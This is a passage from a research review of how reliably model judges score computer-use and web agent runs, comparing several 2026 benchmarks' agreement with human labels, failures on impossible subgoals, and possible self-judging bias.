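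Better evidence helps a judge decide whether a run succeeded. In *EVIDENT* (2026), the same judge agreed with people on 58% to 72% of runs when it received raw screenshots, and on 89% to 97% when an earlier step had extracted the relevant evidence from them. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge inspect files and settings after the run, so it can tell whether text on the screen was saved. On OSWorld, a Gemini 3 Flash judge that read the trajectory once passed 27.9% of the runs that the official checker had failed. When it could inspect the machine and abstain if the evidence was insufficient, the same model passed 13.9%. The checker may have been wrong about some of the runs the judge passed.

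Rosset and colleagues reduced wrong passes further with their Universal Verifier, which writes separate criteria for each task and finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. On two sets of web runs, it passed 1% and 8% of real failures, compared with 45% and 60% for the older judge used with WebVoyager. It also failed about a third of real successes, so its scores may be too low. GPT-5's success rate on WebVoyager tasks fell from 90.6% to 71.0% when the Universal Verifier judged the runs.

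Adding judges helps much less. In *OSReward*, a majority vote among three top judges beat the best of them by only about one point, because they tended to be wrong about the same runs. Jang and colleagues found that on iPhone tasks, neither larger judges nor judges from the same family as the agent agreed better with people.

Some judges agree closely with people in a particular setting. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports 97.0% agreement (κ = 0.94) across 16 applications. Of 480 runs that its judge passed, people considered five only partly successful and none a complete failure. Because results vary this much between judges, a benchmark's judge needs its own comparison with people, on runs like those it will score.

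### Impossible subgoals and partial progress

*OSWorld-Pro* compares its judge with people on each kind of label. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer. The human scores come from a second person who independently labelled the same runs.

| What the label records | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
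|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step is aimed at | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| Whether the subgoal is possible | 61.9% | 91.6% |
| Whether the step makes progress | 74.7% | 94.1% |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 94.3% | 97.6% |

The judge is almost as good as a person at recognising a completed subgoal but much worse at recognising an impossible one. People marked the subgoal as impossible in 15.3% of cases and the judge in 5.1%, so it found at most about a third of the impossible ones. Its macro-F1 for recognising impossible subgoals was 61.9%, but a judge that never marked anything as impossible would still get about 46%. More reasoning didn't help, since the judge marked 9.7% as impossible when it answered without any.

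Even a careful reader can find it hard to tell whether a subgoal is impossible. A menu option that seems to be missing may not exist, or it may be in a submenu that the agent never opened. Readers can also disagree about whether an agent has made progress, for example when it adds a feature to a program and introduces a bug in the same edit.

These weaknesses matter most for the figures on action types and wasted steps, which depend on labels for progress and feasibility. A gap of a few points between two models' click figures is weak evidence of a real difference, but the judge's errors could hardly explain the gap between MiniMax M3's 39% and Claude Opus 4.8's 92.5%.

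The task scores are more reliable, because they depend on completion and use people's decisions about which subgoals are possible. But the judge gets 5.9% of subgoals wrong, and one error can change the result for a whole task. If its errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one subgoal in about 42% of tasks with nine subgoals. The comparison with people covers steps, subgoals and the average share of subgoals completed, but not how often the judge is right when it marks every subgoal in a task as completed.

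GPT-5.6 Sol also judged its own runs. Its scores placed it below four Claude models on whole tasks, and *OSWorld-Pro* takes this as a sign that it doesn't favour itself. On subgoals, however, the three GPT-5.6 models have the three highest scores. Those scores may be accurate, but having people label a sample of both families' runs would test for bias better than the ranking does.

Finding the exact step where a run went wrong is harder still. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four model judges all chose the same step in only 3 of 57 runs, although in 56 runs at least two were within one step of each other. The two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more than with GPT-5.5 or o3, so agreement between closely related models can make a diagnosis look more reliable than it is. The audit avoided this problem by using models from two companies, and their κ of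 0.41 on causes is the more realistic guide to how far to trust such diagnoses.
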